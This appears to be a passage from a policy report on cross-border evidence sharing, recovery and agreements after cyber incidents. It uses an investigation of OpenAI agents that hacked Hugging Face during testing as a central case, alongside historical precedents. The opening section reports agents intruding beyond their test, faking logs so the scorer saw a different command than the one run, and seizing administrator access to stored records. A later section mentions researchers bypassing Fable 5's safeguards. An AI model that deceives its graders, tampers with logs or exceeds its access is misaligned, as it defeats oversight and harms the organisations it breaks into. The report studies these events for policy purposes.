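OpenAI chose the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions to answer. Their remit excluded everything else, including how far the intruders had penetrated, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it and whether OpenAI's own inquiry was sound. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. They also could not run the prototype, because OpenAI had encrypted it and locked it away. This precaution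 was sensible, but it ruled out the most direct test of whether the model would do the same again.

The selection of data also mattered. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler, broader search, with some overlap. They substantially revised their report after each return visit. Foreign inspectors who had negotiated access for only the original two days would have left with a much worse account, even though nobody had tried to deceive them.

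The investigators estimated how much was missing by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. The rest had disappeared partly because the agents' workspaces had reset.

Some of the surviving records were false. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had made the log display one command while they ran another. These were obvious small tests, and the agents meant to fool the scorer, not human investigators. But Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that they had missed better fakes. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the messages, agents had also gained administrator access to the system that stored them. The investigators think it unlikely that the agents altered the messages in any way that mattered. Still, anyone checking a company's logs after an AI incident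 needs to ask whether the agent tampered with them without the company's knowledge, as well as whether the company did.

The three investigators could not read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident they would have caught them. A rival government would be unlikely to accept this arrangement. It would want its own analysts to use a model it trusted on its own computers, but OpenAI would be very reluctant to let its unredacted transcripts leave its premises.

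OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators state that, apart from the gaps they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls in drafting. In *The Crowd in the Machine*, an academic analysis of the agents' behaviour, Simon (2026) treats the public record as partial evidence because the full transcripts remain sealed and others have selected, summarized and sometimes redacted what is available.

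OpenAI's own report is more convincing when it discloses facts that embarrass the company. For example, it discloses that staff had traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test on 27 June and decided they did not need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with such missed warnings.

### Whether any government carried the evidence

No public account shows evidence passing between OpenAI and Hugging Face through a government. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites Reuters' sources, who said OpenAI noticed what its agents had done only after somebody notified the FBI. The FBI therefore had an early chance to connect the two companies, but they made the connection by talking directly to each other. Hugging Face's chief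 executive, Clément Delangue, then said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether his company would withdraw its complaint.

The investigation by METR and Redwood did not need diplomacy either. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Delangue publicly asked OpenAI on 25 July to release the details of the hack for others to study. OpenAI agreed terms with the investigators four days later. Public pressure and OpenAI's interest in looking trustworthy are enough to explain the agreement.

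The case is a weak test of diplomacy, however, because Hugging Face, though founded by Frenchmen, is an American company too. Evidence crossed a border mainly when the European Union asked for it. According to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organizations during tests, had both briefed them before going public.

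In October, the Commission demanded details of the companies' security, outside evaluations and monitoring as part of its investigation, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German report relaying Euronews. The Commission had not found any violation. Its authority is in dispute because the EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. One Commission official argued that the law can apply once a model escapes from a test and affects the European market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face breach reportable under the act but warns that future incidents may not be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission knew about "RubyGems", an incident discovered later, and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report.

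The Commission was acting as a market regulator and could send its questions without the American government's help. It has leverage over OpenAI because the company wants to keep its European customers. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China, so if its agents broke into a Chinese company, the Chinese government would lack comparable leverage and would have to go through the American government.

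### Two refusals

Estonia tried to get evidence from a hostile neighbour in 2007. After it moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn that April, floods of junk traffic disrupted the websites of its government, banks and newspapers for about three weeks. On 10 May Estonian prosecutors asked Russia to help identify suspects, citing a legal assistance treaty between the two countries. Russia refused in late June, claiming that the treaty did not cover the investigative steps requested. The prosecutors disagreed, but they had nobody to appeal to. An Estonian court convicted only one person, a student living in Estonia, and imposed a fine equivalent to about $1,600.

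The refusal protected whoever in Russia was responsible and left Estonia without evidence that might have shown whether the attacks were a state operation or the work of a crowd of angry volunteers. The refusal itself is weak evidence that the Russian state organized them, because an innocent government might also have refused to help a neighbour it was quarrelling with, or to hand over patriotic citizens.

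In the Sony case, the victim's government refused a joint investigation with the accused state. Hackers stole and published files from Sony Pictures in November 2014 and destroyed data on its computers. On 19 December the FBI blamed the North Korean government. North Korea denied it the next day, proposed a joint investigation and threatened serious consequences if the United States refused. A White House spokesman replied that if North Korea wanted to help, it could admit its guilt and compensate Sony.

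Washington had little to gain from accepting. North Korea had offered no records, only a process in which it would see what the Americans knew. The *New York Times* reported the following month that the National Security Agency had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, and a joint investigation could have exposed this. But refusing also had a downside. Several private security researchers publicly doubted the FBI's conclusion, and the bureau could not fully answer them without revealing its sources.

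American prosecutors set out a far more detailed case in their 2018 charges against Park Jin Hyok. Their investigation involved about 85 formal requests to foreign countries for evidence. Contact between governments helped in the Sony case, but the evidence came from states that were not under suspicion.

If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing could easily view an American proposal for a joint investigation the way Washington viewed North Korea's offer. The United States could make its offer more credible by handing over some records first.

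### What the cybercrime treaties add

A treaty can speed up a request that both governments are willing to handle. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (the Budapest Convention) has been in force since 2004 and has about 80 members, including the United States but not Russia or China. One member can ask another to have a company preserve data for at least 60 days while it prepares a formal request, which would help with logs that systems overwrite after a few weeks. Each member also keeps a contact point available around the clock.

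In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a second treaty, the Convention against Cybercrime, which has similar rules on preservation and contact points. When it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, it drew more than 70 signatories, including China, Russia, Britain and the European Union, but the United States did not sign there. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and hardly any state had ratified it by the end of 2025.

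Both treaties have a gap for AI accidents because they help states investigate crimes, and their definition of illegal access requires intent. If nobody meant an agent to break in, there may be no crime to investigate and so no basis for a request. Both treaties also let a state refuse if it thinks helping would harm its security or sovereignty. Russia could probably have found a reason to refuse Estonia under either one.

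### Two disclosures between rivals

On the night of 21 October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, which they mistook for Japanese torpedo boats. They sank one trawler and killed two fishermen, and British warships began to follow the Russian fleet. With French help, the two governments agreed to a commission of inquiry, a procedure created by the Hague Convention of 1899. Russia left several officers behind in Spain to testify. Five admirals, from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary, heard witnesses from both sides in Paris. In February 1905 they reported that there had been no torpedo boats and, by a majority, that the Russian admiral had not been justified in opening fire. They added that this did not discredit his military ability or his humanity. Russia paid about £66,000 in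 compensation. A clash with Britain was perhaps never likely, because Russia was already at war and badly wanted to avoid a second one. But the commission gave both governments a result they could defend at home, which neither could have produced alone.

At a review meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August 1986, four months after the Chernobyl explosion, a Soviet delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov presented a long technical report on the accident to several hundred foreign experts and answered their questions. The experts learned the sequence of events and one dangerous property of the reactor, which could gain power as its cooling water turned to steam. But the delegation mostly blamed the operators. It did not explain that the design of the control rods meant an emergency shutdown could briefly raise the reactor's power, although Soviet specialists had observed this effect at another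 plant in 1983. The foreign experts largely accepted the account. Their advisory group did not shift much of the blame to the reactor's design until 1992, after a Soviet commission had re-examined the accident. Diplomacy made the disclosure possible, but the foreign experts depended on evidence the Soviet Union had selected and did not discover what it had left out.

Testifying in Paris embarrassed Russia somewhat but revealed few of its secrets. An AI developer that shares its transcripts may reveal how it trains its models, so a modern commission would need a way to learn the facts without taking possession of everything.

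### Ways to share without handing everything over

Companies and governments seem to want better arrangements for sharing information. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and research to rank what would most improve AI security. The experts ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second for importance, but only sixth for cost-effectiveness.

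The simplest option is a redacted finding, in which investigators see the full evidence, publish their conclusions and say whether the evidence holder removed anything important, as Wijk and colleagues did. Xiyue suggests releasing evidence according to who needs it. The public would hear whether the company had suspended the model, officials and independent evaluators would get more detail, and only people repairing the damage would receive working attack methods. If another country might be involved, specialists on both sides would exchange limited evidence through a channel they had already set up, before anyone made a public accusation.

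A developer can make later redactions more trustworthy by publishing a cryptographic hash of its logs soon after the incident. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. The developer could keep the logs secret for months and still prove to an inspector that it had not edited them since publishing the hash. The hash would not show that the logs were genuine when the developer calculated it, or that an agent had not already altered them.

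Inspecting the data on the holder's premises lets outsiders examine more evidence without the data leaving the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers an arms control model for this. During a short-notice inspection, a state may cover sensitive equipment and put away papers, provided it tries to answer the inspectors' concerns by other means. Members have never used this kind of inspection, perhaps because requesting one implies an accusation. An AI inspection would also need a computer that both sides trust to search the transcripts, and a way for inspectors to take their notes home without taking the developer's secrets.

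A neutral panel could also investigate, and the Dogger Bank commission suggests that it can include members from the countries involved. Britain and Russia each had an admiral on the five-member commission, and the other three members could outvote them. Members investigating an AI incident would need enough technical skill to notice a missing dataset, and few people with that skill are independent of AI companies and governments.

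### Separating safety from blame

Lawyers usually advise a company to say little if its words may end up in court. California sued OpenAI about three months after the August reports, and the next developer in the same position may be less forthcoming. Aviation handles this problem by separating safety investigations from attempts to assign blame.

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, sets the rules for investigating air accidents. An investigation's sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, and any judicial inquiry must be separate. The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country where its operator is based, may each send a representative, who can examine the wreckage, see the relevant evidence and comment on the draft report. Authorities may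 not release cockpit recordings or witness statements for purposes other than the investigation unless they decide that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. A preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final one, if possible, within a year.

A similar timetable would suit AI incidents. The Decoder reports METR's view that fully investigating an incident, including how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months, while a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts sooner. A government harmed by an incident needs those facts first so that it can decide how to respond.

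Rivals have worked together under the rules even after an airliner was shot down. On 8 January 2020, hours after firing missiles at American forces in Iraq, Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. It denied responsibility for three days. Under the rules, Iran led the investigation because the crash happened on its territory, and the United States could take part because Boeing built the aircraft. After months of delay, Iran took the damaged flight recorders to a French government laboratory, where foreign specialists watched the data recovery. Iran's final report blamed an error by an air-defence crew. Canada and Ukraine rejected it as incomplete because it did not adequately explain why the crew had fired or why Iran had left its airspace open. The rules got the recorders read but could not make Iran investigate its own commanders properly.

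If governments copied these rules for AI, the country with the damaged servers would lead the investigation, and the developer's home state would take part as the country of manufacture. The injured state would then be in charge, whereas Ukraine was not. But an airliner's recorders usually land with the wreckage in the country leading the investigation. An agent's transcripts stay with its developer, so the injured state would still have to ask a foreign government or company for the most important evidence.

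## Restoring systems and recovering losses

A government can usually rebuild its own servers without foreign help once it has copied the evidence. It needs foreign help when something it has to delete, recover or restart is under another country's control. A foreign company can often provide that help directly, so only some of these tasks involve another government.

| Recovery task | What has to happen abroad | When the victim needs another government |
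|---|---|---|
| Removing copies and malicious code | Somebody deletes them from foreign machines | If the host refuses, or thousands of owners don't know about the infection |
| Cancelling stolen credentials | The service that issued them revokes them | Rarely, because the service can do it in minutes |
| Patching shared software | The software's maintainers publish a fix | Rarely |
| Freezing and returning money | A bank blocks the account, then a court decides who owns the money | Usually, unless the bank gives the money back voluntarily |
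| Compensating victims | The responsible party pays | If that party is a state, or a company with no assets in the victim's country |
| Reopening a service | Whoever cut it off restores it | If a government ordered the cut-off |

### Cleaning machines in other countries

PlugX is a spying tool that security firms associate with Chinese hackers, and one version of it spread by USB stick. In September 2023 the French firm Sekoia paid about seven dollars for the internet address used to control that version. Over the next six months, infected machines in more than 170 countries contacted the address. Sekoia found that it could send them a command to delete the malware, but running commands on strangers' computers is illegal in many countries, so it offered the method to national authorities instead. French police began removing the malware in July 2024. The FBI worked with them, obtained warrants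 and deleted PlugX from about 4,200 computers in the United States.

Sekoia had solved the technical problem, but each government still had to permit the clean-up on its own territory. Contact between states clearly helped, although it was between police forces and specialists, and diplomats had little to negotiate.

An AI system that left copies of itself on foreign servers could create the same problem. Gruetzemacher argues that authorities must remove such copies before they lift their emergency measures, or they will be back where they were before containment. One country that left copies running could therefore prevent others from safely reconnecting their networks. He also expects the measures themselves to do a lot of damage, for example by breaking supply chains or cutting power to people on life support. But the largest models need expensive chips, so they can run in far fewer places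 than PlugX could.

Patches are easier to share across borders. Within about a day of the WannaCry outbreak, Microsoft released a free fix even for versions of Windows it no longer supported, and anyone in any country could download it.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft, 2016

In February 2016, hackers got into Bangladesh's central bank and took over its connection to SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment orders. They sent 35 fake orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank kept an account.

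| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Attempted | About $951 million |
| Stopped in New York | About $850 million |
| Paid out | $101 million |
| Sent to Sri Lanka and returned | $20 million |
| Sent to the Philippines | $81 million |
| Recovered from the Philippines | $14 million to $18 million |
| Still missing | $63 million to $67 million |

The theft began on the evening of Thursday 4 February, as the weekend started in Bangladesh. The thieves had disabled the printer that would have shown the bank's staff what was happening. The New York Fed paid five of the 35 payment orders and held the rest for review, reportedly in part because the receiving branch in Manila was on Jupiter Street and a ship under American sanctions was also called Jupiter. A bank handling the Sri Lankan payment noticed that the thieves had misspelled "foundation" in the recipient's name and asked about it.

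Staff in Dhaka had discovered the theft by Saturday, but it was the weekend in New York and they could not reach anyone at the Fed. Banks in Manila were closed on Monday for the Lunar New Year. Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), which had received the $81 million, got Dhaka's request to stop the payments on Tuesday 9 February. About $58 million left the branch that day, and the two banks still disagree about who is to blame. The money then went through a currency dealer and into casinos, which the Philippine anti-money-laundering law did not yet cover. A Philippine court froze the accounts on 1 March, three weeks after most of the money had left.

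A suspicious street name and a spelling mistake saved over 90 percent of the money the thieves had asked for. Faster contact between the central banks could probably have saved more. The New York Fed later set up a 24-hour hotline for central banks that hold accounts with it.

The Philippine government did help afterwards. Kim Wong, who brought gamblers to the casinos, handed about $15 million to the country's anti-money-laundering council in the spring of 2016, and a Manila court declared the money forfeited. The Daily Star's *Bangladesh nears recovery of US$81m stolen funds* reports that the council's director then suggested that Bangladesh file a claim for it. Bangladesh received the money that November. The Daily Ittefaq's *Court defers probe report submission to July 2* (2025) puts total recoveries at around $18 million, apparently excluding the Sri Lankan payment. Other Bangladeshi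 accounts give a lower figure.

The Philippine government no longer held the rest of the money. Its central bank fined RCBC about $21 million, more than Bangladesh has recovered from the country, but a fine goes to the regulator. RCBC returned only $68,000 in February 2016, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. A Philippine court convicted the branch manager of money laundering in 2019, but that did not bring the money back either.

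Bangladesh Bank sued RCBC in New York in January 2019, and RCBC responded with a defamation suit in the Philippines. A federal judge dismissed the American case in 2020. Bangladesh Bank sued again in New York state court, where an appeals court narrowed the claim in 2024 but let part of it continue.

On 18 September 2025 a court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC, according to BSS's *Dhaka Court orders confiscation of $81m from RCBC in BB reserve heist* (2025). The police had relied partly on evidence that the Philippine government supplied under a legal assistance request, so contact between the two states contributed to the order. The police told UNB that they would pursue the money under a UN convention against organized crime, and an adviser to the prosecution called this "a fully administrative process".

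That seems optimistic. The stolen money left RCBC long ago, so the bank would have to pay out of its own funds. It has resisted doing so for years. The order also covers the full $81 million even though Bangladesh has already recovered part of it. The Financial Express' *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank* reports that the police could not say when the money would arrive or whether RCBC had acknowledged the order.

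Some of the delay arose within Bangladesh, where police had postponed their report on the theft 88 times by September 2025, according to The New Nation.

Police can recover much more if they find the money before it moves on. In July 2024 a company in Singapore sent $42.3 million to a fraudster's account in Timor-Leste and discovered the fraud four days later. Singapore's police used Interpol's stop-payment system, and within two days authorities in Timor-Leste had found $39 million still in the account and blocked it. Bangladesh has also had a quicker success, in a case involving a fraudulent investment platform. The Financial Express' *Bangladesh makes history with first recovery of laundered cryptocurrency* reports that police traced about $3.6 million to an international cryptocurrency exchange and had it frozen with foreign help. A British recovery firm helped return the money to Bangladesh.

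Contact between states seems to matter a great deal for recovering stolen money, but mostly in the first few days after the theft. An AI agent that could open accounts and split up payments by itself would probably leave even less time for recovery.

### Compensation for an accident

Bangladesh was at least pursuing stolen money that a known bank had received. After an AI accident, victims may instead want a foreign company or state to pay for repairs.

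In January 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed C$6 million from the Soviet Union. In 1981 the Soviet government agreed to pay C$3 million, without saying it was legally liable. Canada could not realistically have collected this money through its own courts, so the recovery was mostly due to diplomacy.

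A 1972 treaty on damage from space objects gave Canada a strong legal position. It requires the launching state to pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was careless, including damage from private launches. No comparable treaty covers AI, so the home state of a company like OpenAI would rarely owe anything for an accident the company caused, and the victim would have to sue the company. An Australian agency could probably collect from an American developer that does business in Australia, but a Chinese ministry might have to sue in an American court unless the two governments agreed on a payment.

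### Costa Rica, 2022

Conti, a criminal gang that had declared its support for Russia, attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry in April 2022. CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)* reports that the attack disabled the systems for paying taxes and clearing goods through customs. Customs officers went back to paper, and exporters complained of losing tens of millions of dollars a day. Conti demanded $10 million and doubled the figure when the government refused to pay. President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, his first day in office. "We're at war and this is not an exaggeration," he said, according to NBC News' *Costa Rica, 'under assault' is a troubling test case on ransomware attacks*.

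At the end of May another gang, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals. The fund shut down its critical systems, including the national digital health record. Doctors worked on paper for weeks, and staff rescheduled tens of thousands of appointments. The tax and customs systems came back in June, about two months after the first attack.

Early foreign help included ransomware-blocking software from Spain and offers of technical support from the United States, Israel and Microsoft. On 6 May the US State Department offered up to $10 million for information about Conti's leaders. The United States announced the largest contribution, $25 million for Costa Rican cybersecurity, in March 2023, about nine months after the customs system was back online.

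There is little evidence that any of this shortened the outage. The Spanish software could protect machines that the gang had not yet encrypted, but it could not unlock the others. The reward for finding the criminals could not restore the tax system, and the American money was for later defences, such as a centre to monitor government networks. The early technical advice may have saved some time, but nobody has published a comparison of what Costa Rican engineers could have done with and without it. The advice also did not prevent Hive's attack six weeks after Conti's. The case suggests only that a friendly government will pay for better defences after an attack has exposed weaknesses in the old ones.

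The operation against Hive is a better example of how foreign police can speed up recovery. The FBI secretly entered Hive's network in late July 2022 and took the decryption keys, which let victims restore their files without paying a ransom. It gave keys to more than 300 victims who were under attack at the time and over 1,000 earlier ones. German and Dutch police helped it seize the gang's servers in January 2023. But the FBI got in about eight weeks after the attack on Costa Rica's hospitals, and the fund had been rebuilding its systems for most of that time.

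### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Nobody had reported an attack with either one. This precaution caused all of the disruption, and people in other countries wanted it reversed.

Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 went to selected members of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme in which organizations use its models to find and repair flaws in important software. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

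The Commerce Department did not publish the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says it arrived at 5.21pm and cited national security without giving details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, confirms that the government was acting on a report from a partner, Amazon.

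Anthropic considered the danger minor. It gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including much weaker ones, and all of them succeeded. The company had an obvious interest in the result of its own test.

The Amazon report also does not fully explain the order. A way around Fable 5's safeguards is just as dangerous when Americans use it, and it is no reason to restrict Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) mentions another worry that fits the order better. American officials thought Mythos had gone to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

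Allied governments lost a useful security tool in Mythos 5. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries had been using it to look for flaws in systems such as energy, water and health care. The European Union had just negotiated access for its cybersecurity agency. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 American and allied experts signed an open letter against the restrictions.

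These governments could not solve the problem by negotiating with Anthropic, because only Washington could lift the order. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). EU officials also held talks with the White House. According to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, leaders at the G7 summit in France from 15 to 17 June discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American models. They did not agree on one. President Emmanuel Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI that Washington might shut off at any moment. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that he expected progress within weeks.

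He got it, but probably for other reasons. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again. In his letter to Anthropic he cited "significant progress" in the department's talks with the company. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that Anthropic had promised to tell the government about malicious use of its models, and that the department kept the right to bring the controls back.

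The order in which users regained access is the best evidence against a large role for diplomacy. American organizations came first, but allies should have been among the first if their pressure had persuaded Washington. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its foreign partners. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) could only presume that the EU would regain access.

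Allied complaints may still have made the administration keener to settle quickly, since it wants other countries to buy American AI. The G7 summit also helped indirectly. Trump met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, there, and The Next Web reports that the meeting seemed to soften Trump's view of the company. But Amodei was negotiating for an American company with his own president, which he could have done in Washington.

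The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group to settle such disputes. The group might have got an answer on whether hospitals and power companies in allied countries could keep using Mythos 5 while Anthropic's engineers trained the filter, though it would not have sped up the training.

### Damage that nobody can reverse

Costa Rica restored its tax system but could not undo the leak of its data. On 20 May 2022 Conti published more than 670 gigabytes of stolen government files, according to Krebs on Security (2022). A government can change a leaked password, but it cannot make a tax file or diplomatic cable secret again once a rival has read it. Police can make the files harder to find by taking down the website that hosts them, but anyone who has already downloaded them keeps a copy.

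Published model weights are just as hard to recall. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public file-sharing network. Meta sent removal requests to websites, but copies kept circulating. If a dangerous model leaked, governments could still warn likely targets and repair the flaws it was good at exploiting. But they could not find every copy, and safeguards the developer added later would not reach the copies already taken.

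Deaths are the clearest example of a loss that cannot be recovered. In June 2024 a ransomware attack disrupted Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. King's College Hospital later confirmed that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. A settlement after such a death may include compensation, which may help the family, and an apology, which a government may want.

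An agent still running on a server in an uncooperative country poses a different problem, because the host government could stop it but will not. That government may distrust the request, or want to study or use the system. Other states can block traffic to the server, cancel the credentials the agent has stolen and freeze the accounts that pay for its computing. These measures would not delete the agent, which could move before they take effect. A government harmed by the agent could try to destroy the server by hacking or bombing it, but the host might treat this as an attack on its territory. Gruetzemacher excludes the worst cases, in which nobody can regain control, from recovery planning and recommends spending on prevention instead.

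## Agreements that try to stop the next attack

A government that cannot undo an attack may still be able to prevent the next one. It can negotiate with the state that ordered the attack, or with the state where the attackers live.

### How an attack leads to a bargain

After an attack, the victim sees how much it stands to lose, so it threatens a penalty it would not have considered before. The other government promises to stop, and the victim withholds the penalty in return. The promise has to cover something the victim can observe, or the other government can break it without being caught.

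Suppose the other government would gain *G* by continuing the attacks and lose *S* if the victim imposed the penalty. Let *q* be the chance that the victim detects a broken promise and acts on it. The promise is worth keeping if

*q* × *S* > *G*

If *G* is 2, *S* is 10 and *q* is 0.5, the other government gains 2 by breaking its promise but loses 5 on average, so it should keep the promise. The bargain can fail later in two ways. If the hackers become harder to trace and *q* falls to 0.1, the expected loss is only 1 and the government does better by cheating. The two countries might also quarrel about something else, leading the victim to impose most of its sanctions anyway. If that reduces *S* to 3, the expected loss is 1.5, so cheating is again the better choice.

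### The US-China agreement of 2015

American officials complained for years that Chinese hackers stole business secrets. They accepted that governments spy on each other but objected to a state stealing from foreign companies to help its own. The Chinese government called this position hypocritical, especially after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American spying in 2013.

In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with stealing secrets from companies including Westinghouse and US Steel. These were the first US charges against a foreign state's personnel for commercial hacking. China protested and suspended its part in a joint working group on cyber issues. The officers never stood trial. But Su Bin, a Chinese businessman charged that August over the theft of military aircraft designs, pleaded guilty in 2016.

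In June 2015, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, disclosed a much more alarming breach. Hackers had taken the personnel records of about 4 million people and the background investigation files of 21.5 million, with some overlap. The files covered finances, relatives and foreign contacts, which a spy service could use to identify or blackmail American officials. The director of national intelligence called China the leading suspect, but the Obama administration never formally blamed it. By the administration's own standard, the breach was ordinary espionage of a kind the United States would have liked to carry out against China.

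The breach increased pressure on President Barack Obama to act on Chinese hacking. In April he had signed an order allowing sanctions for serious cyberattacks. In late August the press reported that officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies and individuals over commercial theft. On 16 September he called the alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

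President Xi Jinping was due in Washington the following week. Sanctions would have overshadowed the visit, according to *A New Old Threat*, Segal and Laskai's brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Beijing therefore sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate.

The two presidents announced the result on 25 September. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of intellectual property meant to give its companies a competitive advantage. The governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious activity coming from their territory. Ministers would review those responses twice a year, and officials could use a new hotline if a request stalled.

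The United States held back the sanctions but kept them as an option. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama said the question was whether words would be "followed by actions". He said Xi had told him that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and acknowledged that he could not guarantee every American's behaviour either. Obama wanted Xi to assure him that the Chinese government was not sponsoring the theft and would act against private hackers once it knew about them.

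The main promise was hard to check because investigators can sometimes see hackers enter a company's network and copy files, but they seldom see who uses the files afterwards. Stolen navigation software, for example, could help an air force or a manufacturer. The agreement also did not cover breaches like the one at OPM, since those files had no commercial purpose.

In December 2015 China's state news agency said that an investigation had found the OPM breach to be a crime and not a state operation. The *Washington Post* reported that China had arrested several hackers shortly before Xi's visit, but American officials could not tell whether they were the people behind the breach. A foreign government can't learn much from an announced arrest without seeing the evidence.

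### What FireEye counted

The best-known data on whether the agreement worked come from FireEye, an American security company. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating from China or supporting China's interests. The report used evidence from the company's investigations, its monitoring service and the security products on its customers' networks. It counted only intrusions in which someone outside a victim's network had succeeded in getting in.

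FireEye found 262 intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. The number active each month was 60 in February 2013, according to Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*. It fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). A Reuters report carried by Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), puts the fall at 90 percent in two years.

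The monthly figures count every intrusion still active in a given month, so one that lasted a year appears about twelve times. If each intrusion were counted only once, FireEye could hardly have seen more than 70 in one month and only 262 in 40 months. The fall could therefore mean that hackers broke into fewer companies, that victims expelled them sooner, or both.

FireEye also could not count intrusions that nobody had found. Its consulting arm, Mandiant, reported that victims in 2015 typically took 146 days to discover an intruder, so the figures for the spring of 2016 were probably too low. But late discovery cannot explain the fall in intrusions, because it had begun two years earlier.

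In the week of FireEye's report, Segal (2016) doubted in *Cyber Week in Review* that the figures proved anything about the agreement. He pointed out that Chinese hackers might have become better at hiding from FireEye or more selective about their targets, and that the targets might have improved their defences. He also noted that a count of intrusions cannot show whether Chinese companies benefited from them, and the agreement prohibited only theft meant to benefit companies.

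### Why the intrusions fell

The agreement cannot have started the decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. The indictment of the five officers fits the timing better. FireEye's researchers thought Beijing had taken the indictment more seriously than many Americans expected.

Another possible explanation is Xi's campaign against corruption. Since taking power, he had been pursuing corrupt officials, including those who used state resources for private purposes. Some army hackers had probably been stealing secrets to sell. On 30 June 2014, six weeks after the indictment, the Communist Party expelled Xu Caihou, until recently one of the country's two most senior generals, for taking bribes. A hacker who sold secrets on the side would have had good reason to stop that summer, whether he feared American or Chinese prosecutors. FireEye's figures cannot distinguish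 the effect of the indictment from that of the corruption campaign.

Xi was also bringing the military's scattered hacking units under central control. Mike Oppenheim, a senior manager at FireEye, told FCW that this might have caused an "administrative lull in operations". The new Strategic Support Force, which took over the army's cyber operations, was not created until 31 December 2015, so the reorganization came too late to start the fall, though units may have slowed earlier as they prepared for it.

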